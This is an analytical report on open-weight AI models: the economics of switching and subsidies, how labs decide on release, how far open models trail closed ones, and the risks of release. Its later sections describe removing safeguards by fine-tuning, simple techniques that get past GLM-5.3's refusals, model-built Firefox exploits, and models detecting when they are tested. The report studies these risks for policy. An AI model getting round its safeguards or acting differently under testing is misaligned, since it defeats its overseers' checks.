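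There is little evidence on how large k is or how much experience carries over. Xu and colleagues propose an experiment that would give similar teams different amounts of practice with one model, then measure how much work each needs to adapt that model and a rival's. According to a survey they cite of a hundred chief information officers, investment in prompts and agent workflows can make switching more expensive. But when Cursor stopped building on Kimi K2.5, it kept its benchmark and its data on how programmers work, so far more than 2% of its experience seems to have carried over. Cursor is only one company, and an unusually capable one, but if its case is typical, the trap should be rare.

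The absence of rival hosts from the game matters here too, because the harm comes entirely from the higher fee. If a rule required developers to publish their weights for anyone to host, they would struggle to raise the fee. They might also spend less on the next model, but the game leaves this out because it holds the quality of the base models fixed. In a different game, studied by Qiu and colleagues, the developer of a strong model may prefer paying a penalty to meeting a strict standard of openness, so the rule costs the developer money without making the model more open. If the standard and the penalty are both very high, the developer withdraws the model. For weak models, a suitable rule can leave both the developer and the downstream firm better off.

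### Mergers and subsidies

If the established developer and the downstream firm merge, the fee between them disappears. The merged firm chooses full openness because, in the basic version of the game, it is committed to its own model and has no customer to lose. It does more adaptation work in period 1, but it can't switch to a rival that has become cheaper to adapt. With k = 0.10, the merger lowers total welfare from 154 to 112. With k = 0.26, experience is valuable enough to make up for the lost choice, and the merger raises welfare from 159 to 211. Letting part of the merged firm use the rival's model reduces the harm.

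SpaceX's purchase of Cursor resembles this merger, except that suppliers of outside models may cut off the merged firm, as OpenAI said it would do to Cursor. Xu and colleagues assume that the merged firm decides whether to use those models. A downstream firm can therefore lose its choice of models through a merger even if the new owner wants to preserve it.

A subsidy for using models can backfire in a similar way to compulsory openness. Suppose the low fee is 0.8 and a government pays the downstream firm 0.5 per unit of use. For k between about 0.180 and 0.187, the subsidy makes the developer switch from Dominate to Defend. The developer raises the fee to 2.5, so the downstream firm pays 2.0 after the subsidy instead of 0.8 without it. The developer also becomes less open, and at k = 0.185 adaptation work in period 1 falls by about 40%. At lower values of k, from about 0.050 to 0.066, the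 same subsidy moves the developer from Defend to Harvest. Both developers, the downstream firm and its users then gain, though taxpayers pay for the subsidy.

Qian and colleagues are more optimistic about subsidies. They model one provider that never releases its weights and two downstream firms that compete for the same consumers. The provider sets separate prices for fine-tuning and inference. The firms decide how much data to use for fine-tuning, which determines the quality of their products, and then set their own prices. When the government pays part of the provider's computing costs for fine-tuning, the provider lowers its fine-tuning price, the firms use more data, and consumers always gain. The gain exceeds the cost of the subsidy only if computing and data preparation are fairly cheap and the subsidy rate isn't too high.

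The two groups reach different conclusions partly because they study different subsidies. In Qian and colleagues' game, the provider receives more money only when its customers do more fine-tuning, and it has no reason to make adaptation harder because no rival is about to enter. In the other game, the developer receives full payment for every unit of use, subsidised or not, and can raise its fee or restrict openness to protect its future sales.

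Price competition between downstream firms can also hurt consumers. When the two firms compete harder on price, each earns less from a better product and has less reason to fine-tune. The provider cuts its fine-tuning price to win back some of that business, but when computing and data preparation are cheap, the cut isn't enough. Consumers then pay less, but the loss in quality outweighs the saving. More competition on quality always helps consumers, but it reduces the downstream firms' profits.

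These results depend on the assumption that fine-tuning costs rise with the square of the amount of data. Qian and colleagues justify it by the growing traffic between chips, which is not very convincing for a job that takes one chip 13 hours. The usual estimate of training computation rises in direct proportion to the number of tokens. A better defence is that cost can still rise with the square of quality if each improvement in quality needs more data than the last. The larger limitation is the assumption that the firms have only one supplier. With open weights, several hosts could offer fine-tuning and inference at close to the cost of the computing, so one provider would have much less power to change the outcome through its prices.

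## What have the labs said about release, and how close to the frontier are the models they release?

The leading labs have more revenue to lose from a release than trailing labs do, so one would expect the leaders to keep their flagship models closed, whatever they say about openness, and the trailing labs to release more. This has mostly happened, although Meta has reversed course twice since 2024.

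### Small models, old models or nothing

OpenAI's leaders have argued both for and against open release. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge in March 2023 that open-sourcing AI was "just not wise". In January 2025, days after DeepSeek published R1, chief executive Sam Altman wrote on Reddit that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. He added that not all colleagues agreed and that a new policy was not the company's highest priority. On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. It launched GPT-5 two days later without releasing the weights.

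The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, gives a rough idea of how much capability OpenAI held back. The open model, gpt-oss-120b, scores 141 and GPT-5 scores 150. That 9-point gap is slightly larger than the 8 points OpenAI gained in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The open model was about level with o3-mini, a small model that OpenAI had released in January 2025. OpenAI has kept its flagships closed ever since, including GPT-6 Astra.

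Google keeps its Gemini models closed and publishes a separate family of much smaller models, Gemma. Gemma 4 31B, from April 2026, runs on a good graphics card. Few customers would choose it over Gemini for hard tasks, so Google loses little by giving it away.

Elon Musk's xAI has released the weights of old models, Grok-1 in March 2024 and Grok 2.5 in August 2025. Musk called Grok 2.5 the company's best model of the previous year and promised that Grok 3 would follow in about six months. In its May 2026 data, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 and Grok 3 mini as available only through an API.

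Anthropic has never published the weights of a Claude model, large or small.

### Meta's two reversals

Meta launched its open-weight Llama family in February 2023. Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, is the closest a large American developer has come in recent years to fully releasing a frontier model. Epoch AI rated it on a par with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini that September. When Llama 3.1 came out, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that open source was the path forward for AI, and that Meta could afford it because selling access to models was not its business.

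Zuckerberg had become more cautious by July 2025, when he wrote in a note on "personal superintelligence" that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark only as a hosted model. Muse Spark scored 155 on Epoch AI's index, a point behind GPT-5.4, so Meta stopped releasing the weights of its best model at about the time it caught up with the leaders again. Meta had both safety and commercial reasons to keep the weights closed, and outsiders can't tell which mattered more.

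In August 2026 Zuckerberg partly returned to supporting open release. Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* argues for spreading AI widely so that no company or government holds too much power, but it commits Meta only to "resume releasing some open source models soon". Zuckerberg also announced that Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each model met them.

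*Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. 'restrictions'* (Nolan, 2026) described Muse Spark 1.2, which Meta had promised to open, as Meta's most advanced model on the market at that time. Opening it then would have been a full release. But by the time Muse Spark Open came out on 15 October, Meta had already launched Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder. Lambert thinks the open model is most likely Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training. If so, that training lowered its score on Artificial Analysis' index by only one point. Lambert ranks the open model behind GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, and the closed Muse Wonder models behind only Opus 5.5 on traditional benchmarks.

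Meta therefore kept its promise to release that model, but by then it was no longer Meta's best. The release came 66 days after Zuckerberg's essay, which calls even a two-month advantage over rivals "incredibly valuable". Meta may have needed the time for safety training, but the delay also let it have a better model on sale by the time anyone could download Muse Spark Open.

### Companies that publish their best

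Moonshot published the weights of at least four large models in 2026, starting with Kimi K2.5 in January and K2.6 in April. On 23 October it launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, a version of K3 with much more post-training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* calls it the company's most capable open-weight model of its size class and promises the weights by 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed on 5 November that the flagship was on Hugging Face. Moonshot had launched K3 on 16 July and published its weights about eleven days later. Both models were available only through Moonshot's own service until their weights were published, about a week and a half after launch.

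Moonshot removed hacking data from K3.1 Pro's training before it released the weights, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, has the longest record of open releases. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* traces it back to March 2021, when a research group at Tsinghua University published the first GLM model. The company has not always released everything. It launched GLM-4 in January 2024 and released open weights for a 9-billion-parameter version in June. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported on 14 August that only selected security partners could use GLM-5.3, in controlled environments. Lambert dates the model's release to 18 August.

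DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company would not go closed-source, and DeepSeek has since published the weights of V3, R1 and V4-Pro. Alibaba has released more open models than almost anyone, but it is the exception among the large Chinese developers in keeping some of its main models closed. It sold its largest model, Qwen3-Max, only through an API, and did the same with Qwen 3.6 Plus in the spring of 2026.

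American companies returned to large open-weight models late in 2026. Lambert counted more than 20 Chinese open-weight models that were better than the best Western one before the release of Muse Spark Open and Beam, the first model from the start-up Reflection. Thinking Machines, which runs the fine-tuning service Tinker, has an open-weight model called Inkling 2 Small. On 1 December Amazon (2026) released Ergo, which came first among US open-weight models on all seven coding benchmarks that Amazon reported. Amazon, which rents out the computers on which many customers will run Ergo, said customers wanted open weights so that they could run a model on their own hardware or customise it with their own data.

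### The letter of 24 July

In July 2026, reports suggested that US officials were considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Twenty-five companies and organisations responded with an open letter on 24 July. Fortune (2026) reported that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, shared the letter in his first post on X.

Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) begins with the open-source programmers of the 1980s, whose successors wrote software that now supports most of the internet. The signatories expect open weights to help AI spread in the same way, for three economic reasons. Organisations could use cheap, specialised models for most jobs and pay frontier prices only for the hardest ones. Developers, cloud providers and chipmakers would have to compete harder. Customers could keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier.

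The signatories accept that a developer can't recall released weights, and that outsiders can hardly trace modified copies. They still oppose a ban, because attackers will use advanced AI anyway and defenders need comparable models to detect and rehearse attacks. They also point out that closed models can be stolen, and can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. If an economy relies on a few such models, one failure can do a lot of damage. With open weights, many more researchers can look for faults and develop safeguards.

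The letter also defends distillation as a normal way to improve models, which surprised Willison (2026, *Open letters about AI development*). The signatories want targeted laws against unlawful copying of closed models and ask the government to pay for shared datasets and give start-ups more access to computing.

Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Mistral and Hugging Face were among the first 25. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were missing, and that these three had the most to gain from a crackdown. That changed within days. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) listed OpenAI among 32 signatories on 25 July, and Google joined the same weekend. By 3 August there were more than 270, including Amazon and SpaceX, according to Microsoft's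 *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined, as Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* put it. (Mozilla, Hugging Face and Lambert's publication, Interconnects, also signed, so some of the best-informed writers on open models have taken a side.)

The signatures on the letter are a poor guide to which companies will release which models. The signatories ask the government to leave open-weight models alone, but they don't ask any company to publish one. Signing therefore required little of OpenAI and Google, which can consistently support other people's freedom to release models while keeping their own best models closed, as both have done. Thinking Machines, which does publish weights, was not on the August list.

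### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic published its answer, by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 27 July. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". A ban on American businesses using Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition but address neither of Amodei's main fears.

Amodei mainly fears that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for military superiority or repression. This danger is the same whether or not the government publishes the weights, and the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret. To a lesser degree, Amodei fears that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems. Amodei thinks open weights can add to these risks because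 developers can't easily monitor or withdraw them. But the people likely to misuse them are not legitimate American businesses, so a ban on business use would not stop them. Anthropic would rather restrict chip sales to China, crack down on industrial-scale distillation and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

Amodei agreed with much of the letter, including its points about access, competition and customers' control, but disagreed about safety. The signatories expect broad access to help defenders more than attackers. Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely, especially in biology, where a model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly while a defence takes years. He wants to settle the question by testing models before release.

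Anthropic has an obvious commercial interest in there being fewer strong open models, and Amodei knew that critics would say so. His position is still more permissive than its reputation suggests. Under it, a very capable model could be released if tests showed that this was safe, though Anthropic would have no obligation to release one of its own.

### Three months or ten?

The letter's signatories and Amodei both write as if open-weight models will soon be about as good as closed ones. Estimates of the current gap vary. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the best open-weight model 93 days behind in early December. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), put the gap in hacking skills at 4 to 7 months.

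| What is measured | Date of estimate | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General capability since 2023 (Epoch AI) | October 2025 | 3.5 months |
| General capability, January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) | May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| Nine public benchmarks | First half of 2026 | 4 to 6 months |
| Eight private benchmarks | First half of 2026 | 8 to 10 months |
| Cyber capability (AISI) | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
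| Reasoning about furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Cyber capability (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| General capability, best open-weight model (Raschka) | December 2026 | 93 days |
| General capability, best US open-weight model (Raschka) | December 2026 | 177 days |

Some of this spread comes from real differences between skills, and some comes from the methods.

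### Zero days behind, or 71

Raschka uses a single index from Artificial Analysis and compares the date each open-weight model's weights became public with the earlier date when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high.

| Open-weight model | Lag at release | Closed model released that many days earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 days | GPT-4o |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days | o1-preview |
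| Kimi K3 | 95 days | GPT-5.5 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days | Claude Fable 5.1 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 days | Claude Fable 5 |

*The lags are Raschka's. Raschka names the two Claude models, and the other three follow from counting back to a release date.*

By this method Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, but Epoch AI rated it level with the frontier. Raschka and Epoch AI use different indexes, and Epoch AI also treats small differences as noise, whereas Raschka would count them as gaps. On Epoch AI's index in October 2025, Llama 3.1 405B scored 128 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130, which Epoch AI counts as equal.

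Epoch AI's May 2026 estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch AI recalculated the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark scores, and counted an open model as having plausibly caught up if it beat an earlier closed model in at least 5% of the resamples. The average lag is four months by that test, and six months if the open model's best-estimate score must be strictly higher.

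Kimi K2.6, for example, was released on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. K2.6 had not yet caught up with Gemini 3 Pro on a strict comparison, but it probably had under the looser rule, which gives a shorter lag.

The strict figure may be the better one. Epoch AI also measured the gap in points and found that it averaged 8, which it compares to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI took eight and a half months to make that improvement, so "four months behind" suggests a rather smaller gap than the scores do.

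The average lag also depends on which days are counted. An open-weight model falls one day further behind every day until a better one replaces it, so K3.1 Pro's lag grew from 64 days on 4 November to 93 on 3 December. K3's weights and K3.1 Pro's came out about 100 days apart. If Moonshot published a model every 100 days, and each was 64 days behind on release, the lag would rise from 64 to 164 days before each new release and average 114. Raschka's figures measure the lag on release day, when it is smallest, while Epoch AI's May estimate averages over every day.

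Epoch AI's two estimates of the lag, three months and then four, are not enough to show that it grew. The October 2025 estimate averaged over levels of capability instead of days, and its 90% interval ran from 1.1 to 5.3 months.

### Questions nobody has seen before

Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones differ most between public and private benchmarks. The gap is 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on those whose questions are private. Both figures come from the same calculation, which sets a series of thresholds on each benchmark, usually every 5%, and measures the time between the first closed model passing a threshold and the first open model doing so.

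The obvious explanation is that developers of open models train harder for public tests, or let some of the questions get into their training data. Epoch AI thinks the first is plausible and warns that its own estimate may be too low as a result. But private tests also have problems. To keep the questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through third-party hosts, and a badly configured host can make a model look worse than it is. Some closed labs have also had access to supposedly private questions.

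Amazon's results for Ergo give a more recent comparison. Amazon ran the models on DeepSWE, a public coding benchmark, and on tasks it had kept out of Ergo's training, which came from its own businesses, from retail to chip design.

| Model | Weights | DeepSWE | Amazon's held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | 77.9 | 58.6 |
| Amazon Ergo | Open | 74.2 | 65.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 71.3 | 85.3 |
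| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 71.2 | 80.8 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 69.5 | 44.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 69.2 | 55.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 60.1 | 40.8 |

On the public benchmark, K3.1 Pro and Ergo beat both current closed models, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. On the held-out tasks, Opus 5.5 leads K3.1 Pro by 27 points and Ergo by 20. Amazon chose the tasks and built Ergo, so Ergo's lead over other open models deserves some suspicion. Amazon has also invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and sells Claude through its cloud, so it isn't a neutral judge of Opus 5.5 either. Still, GPT-6 Astra also leads both open models on the held-out tasks, and a company launching a model has little reason to exaggerate how far that model trails the leaders.

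The pattern also appears on questions that aren't private. On Terminal-Bench Science, another benchmark that Amazon describes as common, GPT-6 Astra scored 67.9 and K3.1 Pro 35.7. But on Terminal-Bench 4.0, Moonshot reports 65.7 for K3.1 Pro, ahead of GPT-6 Astra's 58.2 and just behind Opus 5.5's 66.4. How far followers lag seems to depend heavily on whether they have concentrated on the kind of work being tested.

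Even so, Amazon's held-out results suggest that open models are less than "8 to 10 months" behind. K3.1 Pro beat GPT-5.5, which came out 195 days before K3.1 Pro's weights. If GPT-5.5 was the best closed model on these tasks in April, K3.1 Pro was less than six and a half months behind.

A buyer could reasonably use the shorter estimates of the lag for routine coding and the longer ones for unfamiliar work. The lag hardly matters for the housing association's tenants' letters, which don't need a frontier model.

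### Hacking skills

AISI tested cyber capability in two ways. It gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or working out what a piece of compiled code does, with five attempts at each. It also put them in simulated company networks and measured how far they got through an attack without help. A full attack on one network takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

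GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the long network attack, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because AISI has few such networks, and because a model can stall if it plans poorly over long tasks as well as if it lacks hacking skill. In AISI's internal tests of models from most of 2025, the lag was 6 to 10 months.

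CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, also concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for cyber work at its release, but still well behind the strongest closed American models.

Epoch AI combined several cyber benchmarks and put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the frontier. The model looks much closer on CyberGym alone, which tests whether a model can find known vulnerabilities. Z.ai reported a score of 84.5%, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. However, a closed model's safeguards may lower its score on a test like this. Fable 5, for instance, hands cybersecurity requests to a weaker model. If that lowered its score, the result fairly measures what an ordinary customer can do with Fable 5 but underestimates what Anthropic can do with it.

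The narrowing of the lag that AISI found may not last. Two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had observed since it began testing. GLM-5.2 matched models from before those jumps. Epoch AI's October estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag puts GLM-5.3 level with the frontier of mid-March to mid-April, so it probably hadn't matched GPT-5.5 either.

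### Models that only the lab can use

All these estimates start the clock when a closed model becomes available for testing. The lab has had it for longer. Suppose the lab has a working model for h days before release, and the open developer has its own for k days before publishing the weights. Then

time from the lab's first use to public download = measured lag + h

lag between the two developers' research = measured lag + h − k

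For K3.1 Pro, the measured lag is 64 days, and k is at least 12 days because Moonshot was already selling access on 23 October. If we guess that Anthropic had a working Fable 5.1 for 60 days before launch, then 124 days passed between Anthropic's first use of that capability and the day anyone could download a model that had it. On the same guess, Moonshot's research was at most 112 days behind Anthropic's.

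Labs can take months to release a working model. OpenAI announced o3, with benchmark results, on 20 December 2024 and released it 117 days later, on 16 April 2025, though the released version differed from the one it had tested. Outsiders usually can't tell how long the delay was, because labs rarely say when a model started working. According to Epoch AI, leading labs sometimes don't release their most capable models at all, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Those models never enter the public record, so any lag measured from that record leaves out their capabilities.

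A customer choosing a model today can ignore h, because unreleased models aren't for sale, but someone worried about a lab's private lead should add it.

None of these methods can show how long an open model will take to match the current frontier until one does. On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368 on Raschka's index and K3.1 Pro scored 337. An open model matched Fable 5.1 after 64 days, but the figure for Fable 5.2 is not yet known.

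### Is broad release unlikely?

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic look very unlikely to release the weights of their flagship language models in the next year or two. The best evidence is that none of them has done so since ChatGPT came out in 2022, even after OpenAI changed its tone in 2025 and a letter split Anthropic from the other two. Their public statements add little evidence, because OpenAI and Google endorsed open weights and Anthropic expressed reservations, yet all three sell their best models in the same way.

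Training cost only partly explains why the leading labs withhold their best models, since Moonshot and Amazon also paid to train large models and then gave them away. The leading labs would lose more revenue by releasing theirs. A leader that fell well behind would have less revenue to protect and might do what Meta did in August. Labs will probably keep releasing smaller and older models, like gpt-oss and Grok 2.5, because doing so costs them little.

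Meta is harder to predict. It published a model near the frontier in 2024, kept its best model closed in 2026 and then promised to open it, all under the same chief executive. A reasonable guess is that it will keep releasing models one step behind its best, because this lets Zuckerberg keep his promise to release "some" models without releasing Muse Wonder.

Labs behind the frontier already release their models broadly, so the claim that they are unlikely to do so is wrong. Moonshot published its best model twice in four months, and Z.ai and DeepSeek do much the same. It is less clear that these labs would continue if they took the lead. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro even though it came within a point of Opus 5.5 on one coding benchmark, which is some evidence that they would. But Alibaba already keeps some of its strongest models closed, large hosts have to pay under K3's licence, and Moonshot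 and Z.ai have begun to take precautions over hacking. A government could also forbid the releases.

As long as several follower labs keep publishing their model weights, the leading labs' refusal to release theirs delays public access to similar models but doesn't prevent it. So far, anyone with enough hardware has been able to download and run a rough equal of a leading lab's public model within about two to ten months of its launch, depending on the task.

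## Does releasing weights put dangerous capabilities beyond control?

If anyone can download a rough equal of a leading lab's model within months, so can criminals, hostile governments and the occasional person who wants to start an epidemic. The usual argument against release has five premises:

1. The model has a dangerous capability, meaning that it can do serious harm or help someone do it.
2. People who download the weights can remove the safeguards.
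3. The developer cannot monitor what they do with the model.
4. The developer cannot undo the release.
5. The release adds more harm than defence.

The argument fails if any of its premises is false, so it can hold for one model but not another. Few people dispute the premises about safeguards, monitoring and recall. Most of the disagreement is about how dangerous current models are and whether attackers or defenders gain more from them.

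### Six versions of Firefox

When Mozilla fixes a security flaw in its Firefox browser, it usually publishes the corrected code before users receive the update. During this interval, which security engineers call the patch gap, attackers can read the correction, work out what the flaw was and use it against people who still have the old version. This used to take an expert a lot of time.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports an Epoch AI experiment that tested whether GLM-5.3, Z.ai's open-weight model, could do the expert's work. The model had up to 48 hours and only the information that was public when each version of Firefox came out. It had to build a web page that would read a file on a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker without the visitor clicking on anything. GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions released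 between 17 September and 26 October 2026. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours.

The $1,000 figure excludes preparation. The team spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and a realistic offline copy of the browser's environment. That is about $17,000 for each of the six versions, which a criminal gang could still afford. The attacks on the most recent versions also relied on a second, unpublished flaw. Mozilla fixed it on 27 October after the team reported it, so later attacks should be harder. Similar attacks on Google's Chrome cost around another $100,000 and failed.

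One browser is a small sample, but the result fits other evidence. Axios reported that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities, by letting it practise in controlled environments. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, found that the model could build complete attacks on its own. In April, Anthropic had limited its own Mythos Preview to trusted defenders because it considered this ability so dangerous. At least one open-weight model therefore has a dangerous hacking capability.

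### 153 beginners in a laboratory

The evidence on biology is weaker. Models do well on written tests. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the best open and closed models of August 2025 scored within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts on one test of practical knowledge related to biological threats. But someone who can get good answers about laboratory work may still be unable to do the work.

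Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people with almost no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without guidance on tasks that model how a scientist makes a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one biologists use to carry genes into cells. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet but no AI. The others could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with the safety classifiers turned off, which is roughly what someone with an altered open-weight model would have.

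The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Completed the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Prediction by experts and forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

*Figures from Hong and colleagues.*

Five of the 76 people without AI succeeded, and four of the 77 with it. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers calculate that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So AI may have slightly lowered the success rate, made no difference, or more than doubled it. People with AI also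 tended to get further through the procedures, even when they didn't finish.

The chat records help explain the small effect. The models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often produced wrong genetic sequences for the DNA task. Both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource.

The result is reassuring about beginners using mid-2025 models, but much less so about newer models or about trained biologists, who can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question. Open-weight models are already more capable than most of those in the trial. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated GLM-5.2's overall ability as similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released four months after the trial ended. However, Hong and colleagues left out the work of acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, which would stop many people before they began.

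### What goes with the file and what stays behind

According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai said it screens risky requests to GLM-5.3, monitors the model's work and trains it to refuse malicious tasks. Someone who downloads the weights gets only the refusal training, because the screening and monitoring run on the provider's computers. Fine-tuning can remove that training as well. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, report that Hugging Face hosts thousands of versions of open-weight models with the safeguards deliberately removed, including hundreds made from gpt-oss.

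Attackers may not need to alter the model. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques, none of which worked on Claude with its safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and chose the tests, so the comparison deserves some caution. But other evidence also suggests that GLM models' safeguards are easy to get past. A consultant at the security firm GuidePoint told Axios that hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help with hacking (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026).

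Closed models' safeguards can fail too, as Fable 5's did in June. But Anthropic could strengthen those safeguards for every user at once, whereas Z.ai can't repair a copy of its model on someone else's computer.

The premise about monitoring is true of private copies but less clearly true of most use, because most people rent access to a model this large from a host, which can look for suspicious requests. Hosts may not look very hard, though. Ament and colleagues, who presented their work as a security exercise, triggered no refusals or other safeguards from any provider of GLM-5.3, including Z.ai. Cautious attackers can also avoid hosts by renting chips and running the model themselves. For a model of Kimi K3's size, that would cost about $29,000 a month at the rates assumed earlier, which a government or a successful ransomware gang could afford but a casual attacker could not.

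Even supporters of release accept that nobody can recall a released model, but AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that the developer is only one of several parties who can prevent harm. Banks can block payments, security companies can fix flaws, and suppliers can control fertiliser and synthetic DNA. These measures would work against misuse of any model, open or closed. But they are slower to change than a classifier, and some barely exist yet.

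Because a release is permanent, the developer has to judge what the model will be able to do after other people improve it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that testing at release can't establish this, since later fine-tuning can weaken a model's protections further. It adds that models can increasingly detect when someone is testing them, which makes the tests less reliable.

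### Harm compared with what?

A dangerous model may add little danger if equally dangerous ones are already available. Researchers call the addition marginal risk:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Suppose 1,000 criminals each attempt one serious attack a year, and 4% succeed with existing tools. A new open-weight model raises the success rate to 5%, so its release adds ten successful attacks a year. If another developer then publishes an equally good model, that second release adds almost none, though it might add a few if the model is cheaper to run or easier to fine-tune.

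A release can also match a closed model, and then the answer depends on who can use that model. Suppose a closed model would also raise the success rate to 5%, but only one criminal in five gets past its safeguards. The overall rate before the release is

0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 4% = 4.2%

so an open-weight equivalent adds eight attacks a year, nearly as many as if the closed model did not exist. If only vetted defenders can use the closed model, the release adds all ten.

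GLM-5.3 is close to this last case. Anthropic had already reported that Mythos Preview built working attacks from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes, and from 8 of 21 fixes for Windows, whose source code isn't public. A developer that compared GLM-5.3 with the best existing model would have found little new, but the criminals didn't have Mythos Preview. For misuse, the right comparison is with the best model attackers can use.

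Marginal risk can also mislead when many developers use it. If each of ten releases adds one attack a year, each developer can fairly call its own contribution small, but together they add ten. If two developers plan to publish equally strong models, each can argue that its release makes no difference because the other's is coming anyway, even though the harm would not happen if both held back. The OpenAI team that studied gpt-oss recognised this problem and recommended that developers also consider the absolute danger.

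### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous a skilled attacker could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could retrain the model extensively but couldn't build a similar one from scratch. They made a version of the model that no longer refused requests, then used OpenAI's best methods to train it further for biology and, separately, for hacking.

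In biology, the retrained model improved substantially. It scored one point higher than OpenAI's o3 on one of four main tests and lower on the others. In outside tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 with web browsing. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" danger level, which in biology means that a model could give a beginner meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. According to OpenAI's model card, the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the retrained model also fell short of that level.

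The extra specialised training did little to improve the model's hacking because most failures came from poor planning, such as wasting time on slow commands or stopping too early. The retrained model still scored below o3 on competition puzzles, and every model failed completely in simulated company networks unless the testers gave it hints. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. An attacker could make that many attempts in private, but would risk being noticed on a live system.

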